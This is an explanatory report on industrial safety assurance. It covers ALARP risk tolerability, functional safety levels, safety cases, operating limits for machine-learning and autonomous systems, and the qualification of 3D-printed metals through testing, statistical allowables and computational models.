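# Safety assurance of new materials, autonomous vehicles and machine-learning-based autonomous systems in industry

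## What does it take to show that something is safe enough?

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that others can check, that a product, process or machine is safe enough to use. Aerospace firms do it before putting a new alloy in an engine, chemical companies do it before workers handle a new substance, and developers of driverless taxis do it before the cars carry passengers. The tests have little in common. A metallurgist pulls metal bars until they break, while a vehicle developer logs miles on the road and in simulation. The reasoning is much more similar across these fields, and most of its vocabulary comes from nuclear plants, chemical works and factory machinery.

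### Hazard, risk and what remains

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives water on a staircase as an example of a hazard. The risk depends on how many people use the stairs and how bad a fall would be. A bottle of acid is the same hazard whether it is locked in a store or open on a crowded bench, but it poses a much greater risk on the bench.

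Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place, and it is almost never zero. A properly controlled risk can still cause accidents, which HSE calls "an uncomfortable thought for many people". HSE lists the belief that it can't among the common fallacies. Only stopping the activity removes the risk entirely, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept.

### How much risk is acceptable?

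The test in British law is whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal settled the phrase's meaning in 1949, in a case against the National Coal Board. An owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may refuse a safety measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The test deliberately favours safety, so an employer may have to adopt a measure that would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because its costs exceed its benefits. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but it gives two clear examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

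Inspectors mostly compare an employer's precautions with recognised good practice instead of weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. An employer who prefers another method must show that it controls the risk at least as well. A new technology may have no recognised good practice, and then the employer has to weigh risk against sacrifice from first principles.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) also gives outer limits for tolerable risk. The limit is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. For a single major industrial site, it proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds once in 5,000 years. These limits originated in nuclear regulation.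 HSE recounts that Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The first version appeared in 1988.

The limit for workers is generous. Risktec, a risk consultancy, equates it with the risk of 116 hang-gliding flights or 200 scuba dives a year. HSE says its limits "rarely bite" because most British industries do much better. Most of the pressure to improve safety comes from the duty to keep reducing risks that are already tolerable.

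Vehicle engineers use a different phrase, "absence of unreasonable risk". Under ISO 21448, an automotive standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle is broken, a developer sets an acceptance criterion, Wagner and Carlan (2024) explain in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*. The criterion can be a number, such as a maximum rate of incidents per hour, or a description in words. They add that what counts as unreasonable depends on the organisation's appetite for risk. The party that wants to deploy the vehicle therefore has much of the discretion over what risk is acceptable. ALARP also requires judgement, but it starts by presuming that the employer will adopt the extra measure.

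A third way to decide what is safe enough is to compare the new product or system with what it replaces, whether that is an existing product or a human. For driverless vehicles this standard is usually called positive risk balance, and it requires the vehicle to cause less harm than human drivers do. Most people find this intuitive, but it is hard to demonstrate before deployment, as Wagner and Carlan acknowledge, because the crash data that would settle the matter accumulate only afterwards. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add, in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, that many of the human or automated systems used as the baseline were never formally certified. An average can also conceal a change in who gets hurt. In HSE's experience, the public may reject a hazard with a low average risk if the risk falls unfairly on children or the elderly. People would presumably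 react the same way to a vehicle that crashed less than human drivers overall but struck more children.

### Remove, guard, warn

Whatever level of safety is required, engineers first try to remove the hazard by design, then guard against what is left, and only then rely on warnings and training. British rules on hazardous substances follow a similar order. An employer must avoid the substance or replace it with a safer one where that is reasonably practicable, otherwise contain it or extract the fumes, and use protective equipment such as masks only as a last resort. Masks come last because they work only if workers wear them properly every time, while removing the substance protects workers regardless of what they do.

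A power press closes two steel dies on a sheet of metal with enough force to crush a hand. The designer could remove the hazard by feeding the sheet through a slot too narrow for a finger. If the job does not allow that, a guard keeps hands out. A warning sign and a training course deal with the remaining risk. Where good practice calls for a guard, HSE requires one however briefly the machine runs.

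### Functional safety and its four levels

A steel plate bolted over the dies protects by being there. A hinged cover with a switch that cuts the power when someone lifts it depends on the switch, the wiring and the brake to protect. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In its basic guide, IEC (2004) describes two ways to protect an electric motor from overheating. A sensor that cuts the current is functional safety, and insulation that withstands the heat is not, although both deal with the same hazard.

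The guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Hazard analysis establishes what the protection must do. In this case, once the cover rises 5 millimetres, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. Risk assessment then establishes how dependable that function must be. The requirement is higher if the possible injury is an amputation rather than a bruise, and if workers lift the cover many times a day rather than once a month for cleaning. The function in this example needs safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

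A SIL is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be. For functions that run continuously or are needed more than once a year, each grade corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, describes SIL 1 as at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. For functions needed less often, the grade corresponds to the factor by which the function reduces the risk.

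| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or frequent use) | Average time between dangerous failures | Risk reduction factor (rare use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | more than 11 years | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | more than 114 years | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | more than 1,140 years | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | more than 11,400 years | 10,000 to 100,000 |

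IEC (2022) gives the example of a machine that would kill someone about once in 10 years without protection. A safety function with a risk reduction factor of 80, which is within SIL 1, reduces that to about once in 800 years. If the same worker always stands at the machine, their yearly risk of death is 1 in 800, which is above the 1 in 1,000 that HSE treats as the limit of what is tolerable. Reaching 1 in a million with the safety function alone would take a risk reduction factor of 100,000, at the top of SIL 4. Changing the design so that the worker does not have to stand there is usually far cheaper.

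Engineers can measure dependability using failure rates like those in the table for one kind of failure, random hardware failures. These come from physical wear and happen at unpredictable times, as when the contacts of a relay weld together. A manufacturer can run thousands of relays, count the failures and calculate a rate, and a designer can add a second relay in case the first one sticks. Systematic failures come from mistakes. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), published by the International Labour Organization, gives the example of an error in specification or design that makes a system fail under a particular combination of inputs. The system fails whenever that combination recurs, and a second copy with the same error fails too.

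Systematic failures matter a great deal in practice. IEC reports an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%, so nearly two thirds of the failures were present before the system entered service. Changes after commissioning caused another 20%, and operation and maintenance caused 15%. The shares are rough because there were so few incidents (44% of 34 is 15 cases), but these results would be very unlikely if worn-out hardware were the main problem.

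IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, states that the probability of systematic failure "cannot in general be quantified", but it lets developers claim a SIL's target failure rate if they have met all the standard's requirements. A function that depends on software can therefore carry a SIL 3 rating without anyone having observed it for 10 million hours. The rating means that the hardware calculation met the target and that the team followed methods which, in the industry's experience, keep mistakes rare. That is a respectable claim, but a weaker one than a measured failure rate would be. The draft also bars any single system of this kind from claiming a rate below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The 2010 edition remains in force for now. Voting on its successor closed on 13 November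 2026, according to IEC (2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of publication.

### The safety case

All of this produces analyses, calculations and test results. A safety case uses them as evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Lee and colleagues describe the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a record that establishes facts people can trust, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

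Suppose a workshop has a power press with a hinged guard 500 millimetres in front of the dies. Opening the guard cuts the power and applies a brake. The top claim is that the press is safe enough for trained operators shaping sheet steel in that workshop. A small safety case might support it like this (the figures are invented):

| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The designers have found the serious hazards | Hazard analysis; injury records from similar presses | Operators and fitters reviewed the analysis, and the records contain no kind of injury that it lacks |
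| The press stops before a hand can reach the dies | Measured stopping time of 0.2 seconds | A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 400 millimetres in that time, less than the 500 available |
| The interlock is dependable enough | Failure data for switch and brake; design review; tests with deliberate faults | The data cover random failures, and the review and tests look for systematic ones |
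| The protection stays effective | Monthly brake tests; training records | Regular tests catch wear before it becomes dangerous |

Writing the argument out lets critics look for flaws in it. Here, a critic might notice that the stopping time was measured on a new brake. If wear lengthens it to 0.3 seconds, a hand can travel 600 millimetres and reach the dies while they are still moving. The claim about stopping therefore depends on the monthly test, which must reject any brake that takes 0.25 seconds or longer. Readers could easily miss that dependence in a folder of separate test certificates.

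Wagner and Carlan describe arguments of this sort as usually inductive, meaning that the evidence gives some support for the conclusion but does not guarantee it. They also warn that a safety case gives a false sense of safety when it no longer matches the system. If the workshop fits a heavier die, for example, it has to measure the stopping time again.

The alternative is a prescriptive standard. A rule specifies the guard, the manufacturer fits it and an inspector checks that it is there. This is cheap to enforce and works well for familiar machines that exist in large numbers, but it works badly for a one-off installation with dangers that the rule's writers never considered. British nuclear operators were among the first to write safety cases, as part of the licensing of their plants. Wagner and Carlan date the concept to 1989, when rules for the British chemical industry called for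 a written report on the hazards of each site. Offshore oil followed after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that the operator of every installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations of 1992 made this compulsory.

A safety case makes the people who run a hazardous operation responsible for explaining why it is safe. HSE sees a great advantage in setting goals this way, because it leaves room for innovation, but also a clear drawback, because both the regulator and the operator must then exercise judgement. In practice, safety cases are often combined with detailed requirements. The draft of IEC 61508 contains many such requirements and allows a developer to use a safety case to show that a system meets them. Safety assurance for autonomous vehicles has relied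 more on argument since 2020, when the American standards organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard built around the safety case.

### Learned components and operating limits

Now suppose the workshop replaces the guard with a camera that stops the press when a hand comes near. No programmer can write rules for every way a hand might look, so developers collect many thousands of pictures, label each one "hand" or "no hand", and let an algorithm adjust many numbers until the program's answers match the labels. The pictures are the training data, and the adjusted numbers, with the program that applies them, are the model. This process is called machine learning. The camera system now contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) point out a consequence for safety in *The Safety of Autonomy*: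 the system learns its task from examples, so nobody defines its objective directly.

Developers check a model on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 on the test set is good evidence of how the model will perform on similar pictures, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform in a workshop where the lighting is dim or the operators have switched to blue gloves. A difference between the training data and the data encountered in use is called distribution shift, and it can raise the error rate even when no part has broken.

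One response is to state in advance the conditions under which the system may operate. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated limits. Those limits are its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its developers designed it for, such as place, speed, weather and traffic. A robotaxi's ODD might cover the mapped streets of one city, below a certain speed and without snow.

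An ODD gives more protection when the operator controls the surroundings. McDermid and colleagues mention the Docklands Light Railway in London, an autonomous system with a good safety record. Physical barriers limit access to its tracks and a signalling system controls its trains, so the operator can largely make the environment fit the design. The developer of a driverless car can only describe the environment and hope to have described it well. McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay inside its ODD. A sudden rainstorm can put a car outside its ODD mid-journey, with no driver aboard to take over, so the developer also has to show that what the car does next is safe enough.

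## How is a new structural material qualified for critical use?

Qualification means showing that a material and the process that makes it give repeatable, adequate properties. It relies on the maker of a metal part controlling such things as the ingredients, the furnace and the heat treatment. The developer of a driverless car has much less control, because the car must handle the streets as they are. Certification comes after qualification, when an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formally accepts that the finished product meets its requirements.

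### From the laboratory to the whole aircraft

To qualify a new titanium alloy for an aircraft bracket, engineers work up a test pyramid, with many cheap tests of small samples at the bottom and a few expensive tests of large structures at the top. If they only built one bracket and flew it, they would learn whether it survived those flights, but very little about the next bracket. *Recommended Guidance for Certification of AM Components* (2025), published by the Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade body, describes the levels of the pyramid. It recommends the same path for parts made by additive manufacturing (AM), or 3D printing, as for any other material.

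Engineers first make trial batches, examine the grains and pores under a microscope, and find out which steps of the process affect them. They then write a specification that sets the composition, heat treatment, minimum properties and acceptable flaws. A process control document fixes how the factory makes the material, so that later test results apply to what the factory produces. Any danger to workers who handle the material needs a separate assessment.

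Technicians next test coupons, small bars of standard shape, by pulling them until they break, loading them thousands of times or cracking them on purpose. Coupons are cheap enough to test in large numbers, so they provide most of the statistics. But coupons are usually smooth and uniform, while the bracket has bolt holes, thin walls and corners. A small round hole in a wide plate roughly triples the stress at the hole's edge. Engineers therefore also test elements, which are samples that reproduce one such feature.

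Tests of the complete bracket check whether the calculated stresses were right. Tests of the bracket bolted to its neighbours apply combinations of load that are impractical on a small sample. Engineers then test whole components, such as a wing, and finally the complete aircraft, on the ground and in flight. A wing test can reveal that a bolt is overloaded when the wing bends, which a test on a small sample could not. But because the company breaks only one or two wings, it can't learn from these tests how a wing from a weaker batch of metal would behave. Engineers also use the results at each level to check their computer models, which reduces the testing needed for later designs.

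Once the aircraft is in service, metal corrodes, mechanics drop tools on it and repeated loading causes fatigue cracks. A damage-tolerant part keeps the strength it needs for some time after such damage. Engineers calculate how fast a crack would grow and schedule inspections to catch it. If a crack took 12,000 flights to grow from the smallest size that inspectors can reliably find to a dangerous one, an inspection every 4,000 flights would give them about three chances to find it. Inspectors in a hangar often have fewer methods than the factory did, and they can't reach some parts. AIA suggests that the operator may have to replace those parts on a schedule instead.

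### How much strength can a designer count on?

Coupons of the same alloy break at different stresses. The average is unsuitable as a design strength because about half of the material would be weaker. Designers instead use a design allowable, a material property value set statistically from tests. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of all the material that the process makes to the specification exceeds the A-basis value, and at least 90% exceeds the B-basis value. The confidence level allows for the chance that the tested sample was stronger than the population as a whole. If many laboratories repeated the whole test programme, about 95% of them would arrive at a value low enough for the required percentage of the material to exceed it.

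US aviation rules require the A-basis level where the failure of a single member would cause a component to lose its structural integrity, but allow the B-basis level where neighbouring members would then carry the load.

Suppose 30 coupons have a mean strength of 900 megapascals (MPa), roughly the weight of 92 kilograms on every square millimetre, and a standard deviation of 20 MPa. If those figures were exactly right for the whole population, and strength followed the normal bell curve, 99% of the material would exceed 900 − 2.33 × 20, or about 853 MPa. But 30 coupons give only estimates of the mean and the spread. Statisticians allow for this with larger multipliers, called tolerance factors, which for 30 coupons are about 3.06 and 1.78:

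- A-basis: 900 − 3.06 × 20 ≈ 839 MPa
- B-basis: 900 − 1.78 × 20 ≈ 864 MPa

The designer loses almost 15 MPa at the A-basis level because the sample is small. Testing more coupons would recover part of that loss if the mean and spread stayed the same.

| Coupons | A-basis factor | A-basis value | B-basis factor | B-basis value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.98 | 820 MPa | 2.36 | 853 MPa |
| 30 | 3.06 | 839 MPa | 1.78 | 864 MPa |
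| 100 | 2.68 | 846 MPa | 1.53 | 869 MPa |

These values depend heavily on the assumed bell curve. The chance that none of the 30 coupons comes from the weakest 1% of the material is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The A-basis value is therefore usually an extrapolation to metal weaker than any coupon tested, and it will be too high if the weak tail is longer than the curve predicts.

An engineer can set an A-basis value without assuming that strength follows a bell curve or any other distribution, by using the lowest result from at least 299 specimens. The lowest result is too high only if every specimen came from the strongest 99% of the material. With n specimens, the probability of this is 0.99ⁿ, which must be no more than 5% to give 95% confidence. It is 5.004% for 298 specimens and 4.95% for 299. A B-basis value needs only 29 specimens, because the probability is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 specimens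 and 4.7% for 29.

Statistical formulas can't correct for an unrepresentative sample. If all 299 coupons came from one plate, the data would describe only that plate. AIA expects the data to cover the variation that the specification allows, including different raw material lots and heat-treatment batches.

### When the machine makes the metal

A conventional mill makes a block of metal, tests it and sells it with a certificate. A parts factory then cuts the block to shape, which barely changes the metal inside. In laser powder bed fusion, the most common way to print critical metal parts, the machine spreads a thin layer of metal powder and melts the part's cross-section into it with a laser, repeating this for each layer. The machine makes the metal and the part at the same time. As Park and James write in *NASA's Approach to Additive Manufacturing Certification*, a course for engineers,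 "Each machine is a foundry!" Engineers call such materials process-intensive because their properties depend on how the factory makes them as well as on what they contain.

A chemical specification is not enough to qualify a printed metal part, because a part with the right composition can still have defects. Too little laser energy leaves unmelted powder between the layers, while too much creates a deep pool of molten metal that traps pores as it freezes. A thin wall also heats and cools differently from a thick block, so the same settings can produce different grains within one part. Even a heat treatment proven on cast metal may not work on a printed part. AIA cites a standard treatment for cast aluminium that filled a printed aluminium alloy with hydrogen bubbles.

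AIA tells manufacturers to vary as many as eight or ten process settings in planned experiments to find the key process variables, those that affect the finished metal. The manufacturer then fixes these settings and qualifies each machine by serial number. Moving the machine, replacing a relevant component or updating its software can mean qualifying it again. This is laborious, but machines of the same model do differ. The National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Methods for Enhancing Additive Manufacturing Qualification and Certification for Defense Applications* (2025), report the view of Ryan Wicker of the University of Texas at El Paso that different machines can't produce identical parts. He attributed this to differences in how the machines steer the laser, which the machines' makers don't disclose.

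Reused powder also causes a statistical problem. Printers leave much of their powder unmelted, and factories sieve and reuse it. AIA warns that adding results from the most heavily reused powder may give the data two peaks, and the bell-curve calculation doesn't work on data with that shape.

The allowable describes the bulk metal, so designers adjust it for surface finish, wall thickness and operating temperature to get a design value. If tests showed the example alloy kept 90% of its strength at its working temperature, the A-basis value of 839 MPa would become a design value of 755 MPa. Choosing samples for these adjustments is hard. David Furrer of the engine maker Pratt & Whitney told the workshop that properties can vary so much within a printed part that engineers struggle to know where to test it.

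### NASA's rules for printed parts

NASA's main rules for 3D-printed spaceflight parts are in *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Spaceflight Systems* (2021). Machines and operators are covered in a companion document, *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Equipment and Facility Control* (2021), which NASA revalidated without changes in January 2026.

NASA (2021) classifies parts by what would happen if they failed. Failure of a class A part could cause a catastrophe or another serious hazard, or end the mission. Failure of a class C part would cause at most a minor inconvenience, and class B covers everything in between. Some trivial items are exempt. The table lists the minimum tests for metal parts made in a powder bed, excluding the extra tests for interrupted builds and special requirements.

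| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests to qualify the process | 15 tensile, 15 fatigue, 3 fracture toughness, 6 tensile at other temperatures | 15 tensile, 10 fatigue, 3 tensile at other temperatures | 6 tensile |
| Test bars printed with a one-off build | 6 tensile, 2 fatigue | 6 tensile, plus 2 fatigue for the riskiest parts | 2 tensile |
| Inspection for flaws | Whole surface and volume, with measured ability to find flaws | Whole surface and volume, calibrated on reference samples | None required |

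Within classes A and B, a number from 1 to 4 reflects how heavily the part is loaded and how risky it is to print. To count as lightly loaded, a part must meet several criteria, including a margin of at least 0.3 on ultimate strength. The margin is the design value divided by the product of the working stress and the safety factor, minus one. With a design value of 755 MPa, a working stress of 400 MPa and a safety factor of 1.4, the margin is 755 ÷ 560 − 1, or 0.35, which meets this criterion. NASA scores printing risk by adding up points, and a total of five or more means high risk. A part that engineers can neither fully inspect nor adequately test under load gets five points for that alone.

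Park and James classify a pipe that carries liquid oxygen to a rocket engine at −174 °C and about 115 times atmospheric pressure. A leak could destroy the vehicle, so the pipe is class A. Its loads are modest for its strength and inspectors can reach its surfaces, so it is rated A4, the lowest risk within that class. The engineers still planned to test it at twice its maximum design pressure and inspect it with ultrasound and X-rays.

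Witness specimens are bars that a factory prints alongside a part. For class A and B parts, NASA compares them with the normal output of the process instead of with the minimum strength that designers rely on. Suppose six bars of the example alloy average 860 MPa and each exceeds the A-basis value of 839 MPa. All six would pass a minimum-strength test, but their average is nearly five standard errors below the usual 900 MPa, so something in the process has almost certainly changed.

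Before production, engineers cut up a trial part and examine the inside. Once they approve the process, they lock it, including the file that drives the printer, which they identify by a digital fingerprint. The rules also exclude printers that adjust their own settings during a build, unless NASA approves an exception. Park and James explain that the engineers would then have to prove that the algorithm making the adjustments is reliable.

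### Flaws that strength tests miss

Witness specimens reveal changes that affect the whole build but can miss a brief fault in a few layers. NASA acknowledges that no set of process controls yet rules out every way printing can fail, so it inspects every class A part. When a factory qualifies its process for class A or B parts, engineers also examine polished cross-sections at 50 times magnification or more. Pores that take up over 0.25% of the volume, or a single pore wider than 0.1 millimetres, may count against the process even if they do not measurably weaken the metal, because they suggest poor control.

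Strength figures can be misleading, as a ground test of a printed rocket thrust chamber showed. Park and James report that the chamber, made of a copper alloy for a reusable lander engine, had started successfully several times before it broke apart about 11 seconds into the main stage of another firing. Investigators found unmelted particles and irregular pores, concentrated where the printer had stopped and restarted. The factory had treated the metal by hot isostatic pressing, which uses heat and high-pressure gas to close pores, but some had stayed open. The build logs showed nothing wrong, and witness specimens printed with different kinds of restart had similar tensile strength and similar resistance to heavy repeated loading. NASA's rules require the factory to record and resolve any unplanned interruption as a fault.

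Shipbuilders learned a similar lesson from ships already in service. During the Second World War, American yards welded hulls instead of riveting them because welding was faster. In January 1943 the new tanker Schenectady cracked almost in two while moored in calm water at Portland, Oregon, and other welded ships broke at sea. The steel passed ordinary tensile tests but turned brittle in the cold. Cracks started at sharp hatch corners and poor welds, and welded hulls had no riveted seams to stop them. Yards rounded the corners and riveted on straps to stop cracks, and later specifications for ship steel required toughness in the cold as well as strength. Testing a welded hatch corner at winter temperatures, one level above the coupon in the pyramid, would probably have exposed the weakness.

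All printed metal contains imperfections. AIA calls an imperfection an anomaly, and a defect only if it exceeds the limit set for the part. The tested coupons contain anomalies too, so the allowables already include the effect of flaws of that size. An inspection method that can detect flaws that small allows inspectors to reject parts with worse ones, but a coarser method could let those parts pass. AIA advises against relying on a coarser method for critical parts, and it expects the manufacturer to demonstrate that the process does not produce flaws worse than those in the coupons. To deal with flaws too small to detect, a manufacturer can plant the smallest detectable flaw at the most critical point of a part and test it, or gain experience with less critical parts first. The FAA took part in AIA's working group, but the guidance is an industry recommendation and does not necessarily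 represent the FAA's view.

### Time and money

Douglas Hofmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory told the National Academies workshop that qualifying one printed alloy for spacecraft cost about $2 million, a round figure he gave without a breakdown. His laboratory had worked on printed metal since 2009 and began qualifying it for flight around 2018. Park and James report that individual tests are slow too, often taking three months or more from printing a specimen to getting results from the fully heat-treated metal. A factory that keeps printing in the meantime risks having to scrap everything it has made.

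Makers of conventional parts can often look up allowables in a shared handbook based on decades of testing, but companies that print metal commonly have to produce their own. They can save money by qualifying the metal for a single part, but AIA doubts that this is economical for many parts and suggests grouping similar parts into families that share data. Changing equipment adds to the cost. Hofmann warned that the shrinking market for commercial printers could force laboratories to repeat qualifications if their suppliers disappeared. Ed Herderick of the testing company NSL Analytical warned that the cost of testing from scratch could keep the industry using inferior machines, and he called for quicker ways to requalify equipment after a change.

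## Can computer models and machine learning replace material tests?

A full set of allowables for one metal and one process costs more than $1 million and takes over 18 months, as Glaessgen, Gorelik and colleagues report in *Computational Materials for Qualification and Certification (CM4QC) Strategy Document* (2026). Two kinds of computer model could reduce that cost. A physics-based model calculates a metal's strength from how it melts and freezes. A machine-learning model predicts the strength of untested metal from patterns in process data and past test results. Companies already use models to choose materials and process settings during development, but US aviation authorities do not yet trust them to supply the strength values used for certification.

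### Calculating strength from physics

Aircraft engineers routinely calculate the stresses in a part, and the FAA accepts such calculations when tests support them. But engineers still compare those stresses with a strength measured by testing coupons, which are small samples of the material. A physics-based materials model would calculate the strength as well.

For a laser-printed part, engineers first work out how the temperature at each point rises and falls as the laser passes. From this they calculate the size and shape of the molten metal pool, which affects where pores form. The cooling rate helps them predict the size and arrangement of the grains, and the grains and pores together determine the strength.

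Nobody can simulate the printing of a whole part in full detail, because the molten pool is about 0.1 millimetres across and changes within microseconds, while the part may be 10 centimetres long and take days to print. Modellers often treat one or more whole layers as if they heated up at once. This works fairly well for predicting how a part will warp, but it leaves out the detail needed to predict its grains.

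The step from grains to strength can be simple. The Hall–Petch equation relates yield strength, the stress at which a metal starts to deform permanently, to the grain diameter *d*:

yield strength = σ₀ + k/√d

The constants σ₀ and k differ between metals, so engineers have to measure them. Suppose coupons with grains 25 micrometres across yield at 420 MPa, and coupons with 9-micrometre grains yield at 500 MPa. Then σ₀ is 300 MPa and k is 600 MPa·μm^½, and engineers can use the equation to predict a yield strength of 450 MPa for 16-micrometre grains without testing a coupon with grains of that size.

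A model can save even more tests when a part varies from place to place. Suppose a bracket has walls of four thicknesses, and the factory prints it in three positions and two orientations (the figures are invented). Testing 30 coupons for each of the 24 combinations takes 720 coupons. With a model, engineers might use 60 coupons to set its constants, calculate the strength of all 24 combinations, and test 30 coupons from each of the four that look weakest or most uncertain. They would then test a total of 30 coupons from the remaining combinations to check for weak ones that the calculations missed. This takes 210 coupons, provided the checks succeed.

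### Learning strength from test results

A machine-learning model works without equations for heat or grain growth, but it needs more varied data. Conventionally, a factory prints at least 30 coupons at one combination of laser power, speed and other settings, and another 30 if it changes any of them. The software company Senvol instead spreads coupons evenly over the whole range of settings and fits a model to the results. The model then predicts the average strength and scatter for any combination in the range, including untested ones. Engineers can use the same coupons to choose the best settings and calculate allowables.

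Senvol tried this on 17-4 PH stainless steel in a project for the US Army. Its partners included Lockheed Martin and the research organisation Battelle, according to ASM International, a society of materials engineers. The society's magazine, Advanced Materials & Processes (2023), compared the results with S-basis values from the standard US metals handbook. An S-basis value is a minimum strength that can be based on tests of as few as 30 coupons.

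| Printer settings | Property | Machine learning | Conventional | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strength before speed | Tensile strength | 154.9 | 159.4 | −2.8% |
| A: strength before speed | Yield strength | 153.0 | 153.2 | −0.1% |
| B: strength balanced with speed | Tensile strength | 160.6 | 164.4 | −2.3% |
| B: strength balanced with speed | Yield strength | 156.5 | 157.1 | −0.4% |

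The magazine labels these figures as megapascals, but the steel is about seven times stronger than that, so the correct unit is almost certainly thousands of pounds per square inch.

The agreement is good, and all four errors are on the safe side, but four values are too few to show that errors would always be on that side. The conventional figures are also uncertain. In the titanium example from the previous section, chance alone would move the A-basis value by about 1% from one set of 30 coupons to the next. Oddly, the settings chosen for strength gave lower values than the compromise settings under both methods. This may be because an allowable depends on scatter as well as average strength.

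Whether the method saves money depends on how many allowables a company needs, because one set of training data can produce any number of them. If the training set took 300 coupons (an invented figure) and the conventional method took 30 for each combination of settings, the two would use the same number of coupons at ten combinations. Confirmation tests would raise that break-even number.

Senvol has been fairly modest about the result. The trade article *Senvol Machine Learning Software Demonstrates Accurate Prediction of 3D Printed Metal Performance* describes the values as "analogous to" allowables, because nobody had formally certified them. In 3D Printing Industry's *Senvol demonstrates new machine learning driven approach for material allowables*, the company's president, Zach Simkin, said that using machine learning for allowables was "still a work in progress".

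### Judging a part from the printer's sensors

An allowable describes what a process normally produces, whereas sensors in the printer might show whether one particular part came out well. In *A Data-Driven Framework for Direct Local Tensile Property Prediction*, Scime, Joslin and colleagues (2023) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory predicted the strength of stainless steel at each place in a part from images of the powder bed, readings from the machine's sensors and the path of the laser. They trained a sequence of models on 6,299 tensile specimens, about 210 times the 30 coupons needed for an S-basis value, so the method can only be worthwhile if it is used for many parts.

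An overlapping Oak Ridge team wants to use such predictions to certify parts for nuclear reactors. Huning, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Advancement of Certification Methods and Applications for Industrial Deployments*, propose running a series of models, with a person checking each model's output before the next one runs. They reject the popular phrase "born qualified" because an extensive test programme must first establish how the sensor data relate to strength, and some finished parts would still need inspection. They recommend starting with one steel, one printing method and one property, tensile strength, and foresee significant challenges beyond those limits. They assume that the total cost will be lower than for conventional parts, but present this as a hypothesis still to be tested.

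Finding a fault late is expensive. *Scientific Foundations and Approaches for Qualification of Additively Manufactured Structural Components* (Kramer, LeBrun and Pegues, 2024) considers a factory with five printers, each making 20 parts a day at $200 a part. Conventional tests would take 14 to 37 days to reveal a bad build. If the fault affected everything printed in the meantime, the factory would scrap parts worth $280,000 to $740,000.

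Their remedy needs no machine learning. A technician removes a small coupon from the build with a wrench and twists it until it breaks, which gives a result within hours. In their experiments, the test could detect a single badly printed layer. However, it can miss smaller pores, because their stainless steel is so tough that it takes a lot of unmelted powder to weaken the coupon noticeably. Sensor-based models will have to outperform this cheap test to justify their cost.

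### The FAA and NASA strategy

A steering group of 31 people from government, industry and universities wrote the strategy document of March 2026. Edward Glaessgen of NASA and Michael Gorelik of the FAA lead the group, which includes engineers from Boeing, GE Aerospace and Lockheed Martin. The document is a joint FAA and NASA report, but it does not set policy, and its views are those of its authors. The group concentrates on printed metal and expects most of the approach to apply to other process-intensive materials.

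Glaessgen and colleagues want models to make testing smarter rather than replace it. They expect that in the next five years, existing software will help engineers choose which tests to run. Models could identify the parts of a component that most need inspection, or help design coupons whose metal matches that of the part. Later, models could shorten the several months it can now take to requalify a printer after a change. They could also help a factory decide whether to scrap a part after a production fault. The group also calls for methods to produce "hybrid allowables", which would combine test data with predictions. A long-term goal is to use models to design new alloys and predict how parts made from them will perform.

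Current rules limit how far models can replace material tests. FAA rules on airframe materials accept only test data. The agency's rules on fatigue and damage tolerance allow analysis supported by tests, but typically do not specify how much testing is enough. NASA's standard for printed parts neither forbids nor endorses materials models.

The group proposes five maturity levels for a simulation:

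| Level | What its developers and users have shown | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They have defined the model and its purpose, but its accuracy is largely unproven | Physical insight |
| 2 | It can rank options or show trends, but validation is incomplete | Informing other work |
| 3 | It works in a limited set of validated cases | Mainly research |
| 4 | It works in the cases that industry needs | Guiding design, with an occasional direct effect on qualification |
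| 5 | Industry uses it widely | Direct use in qualification and certification |

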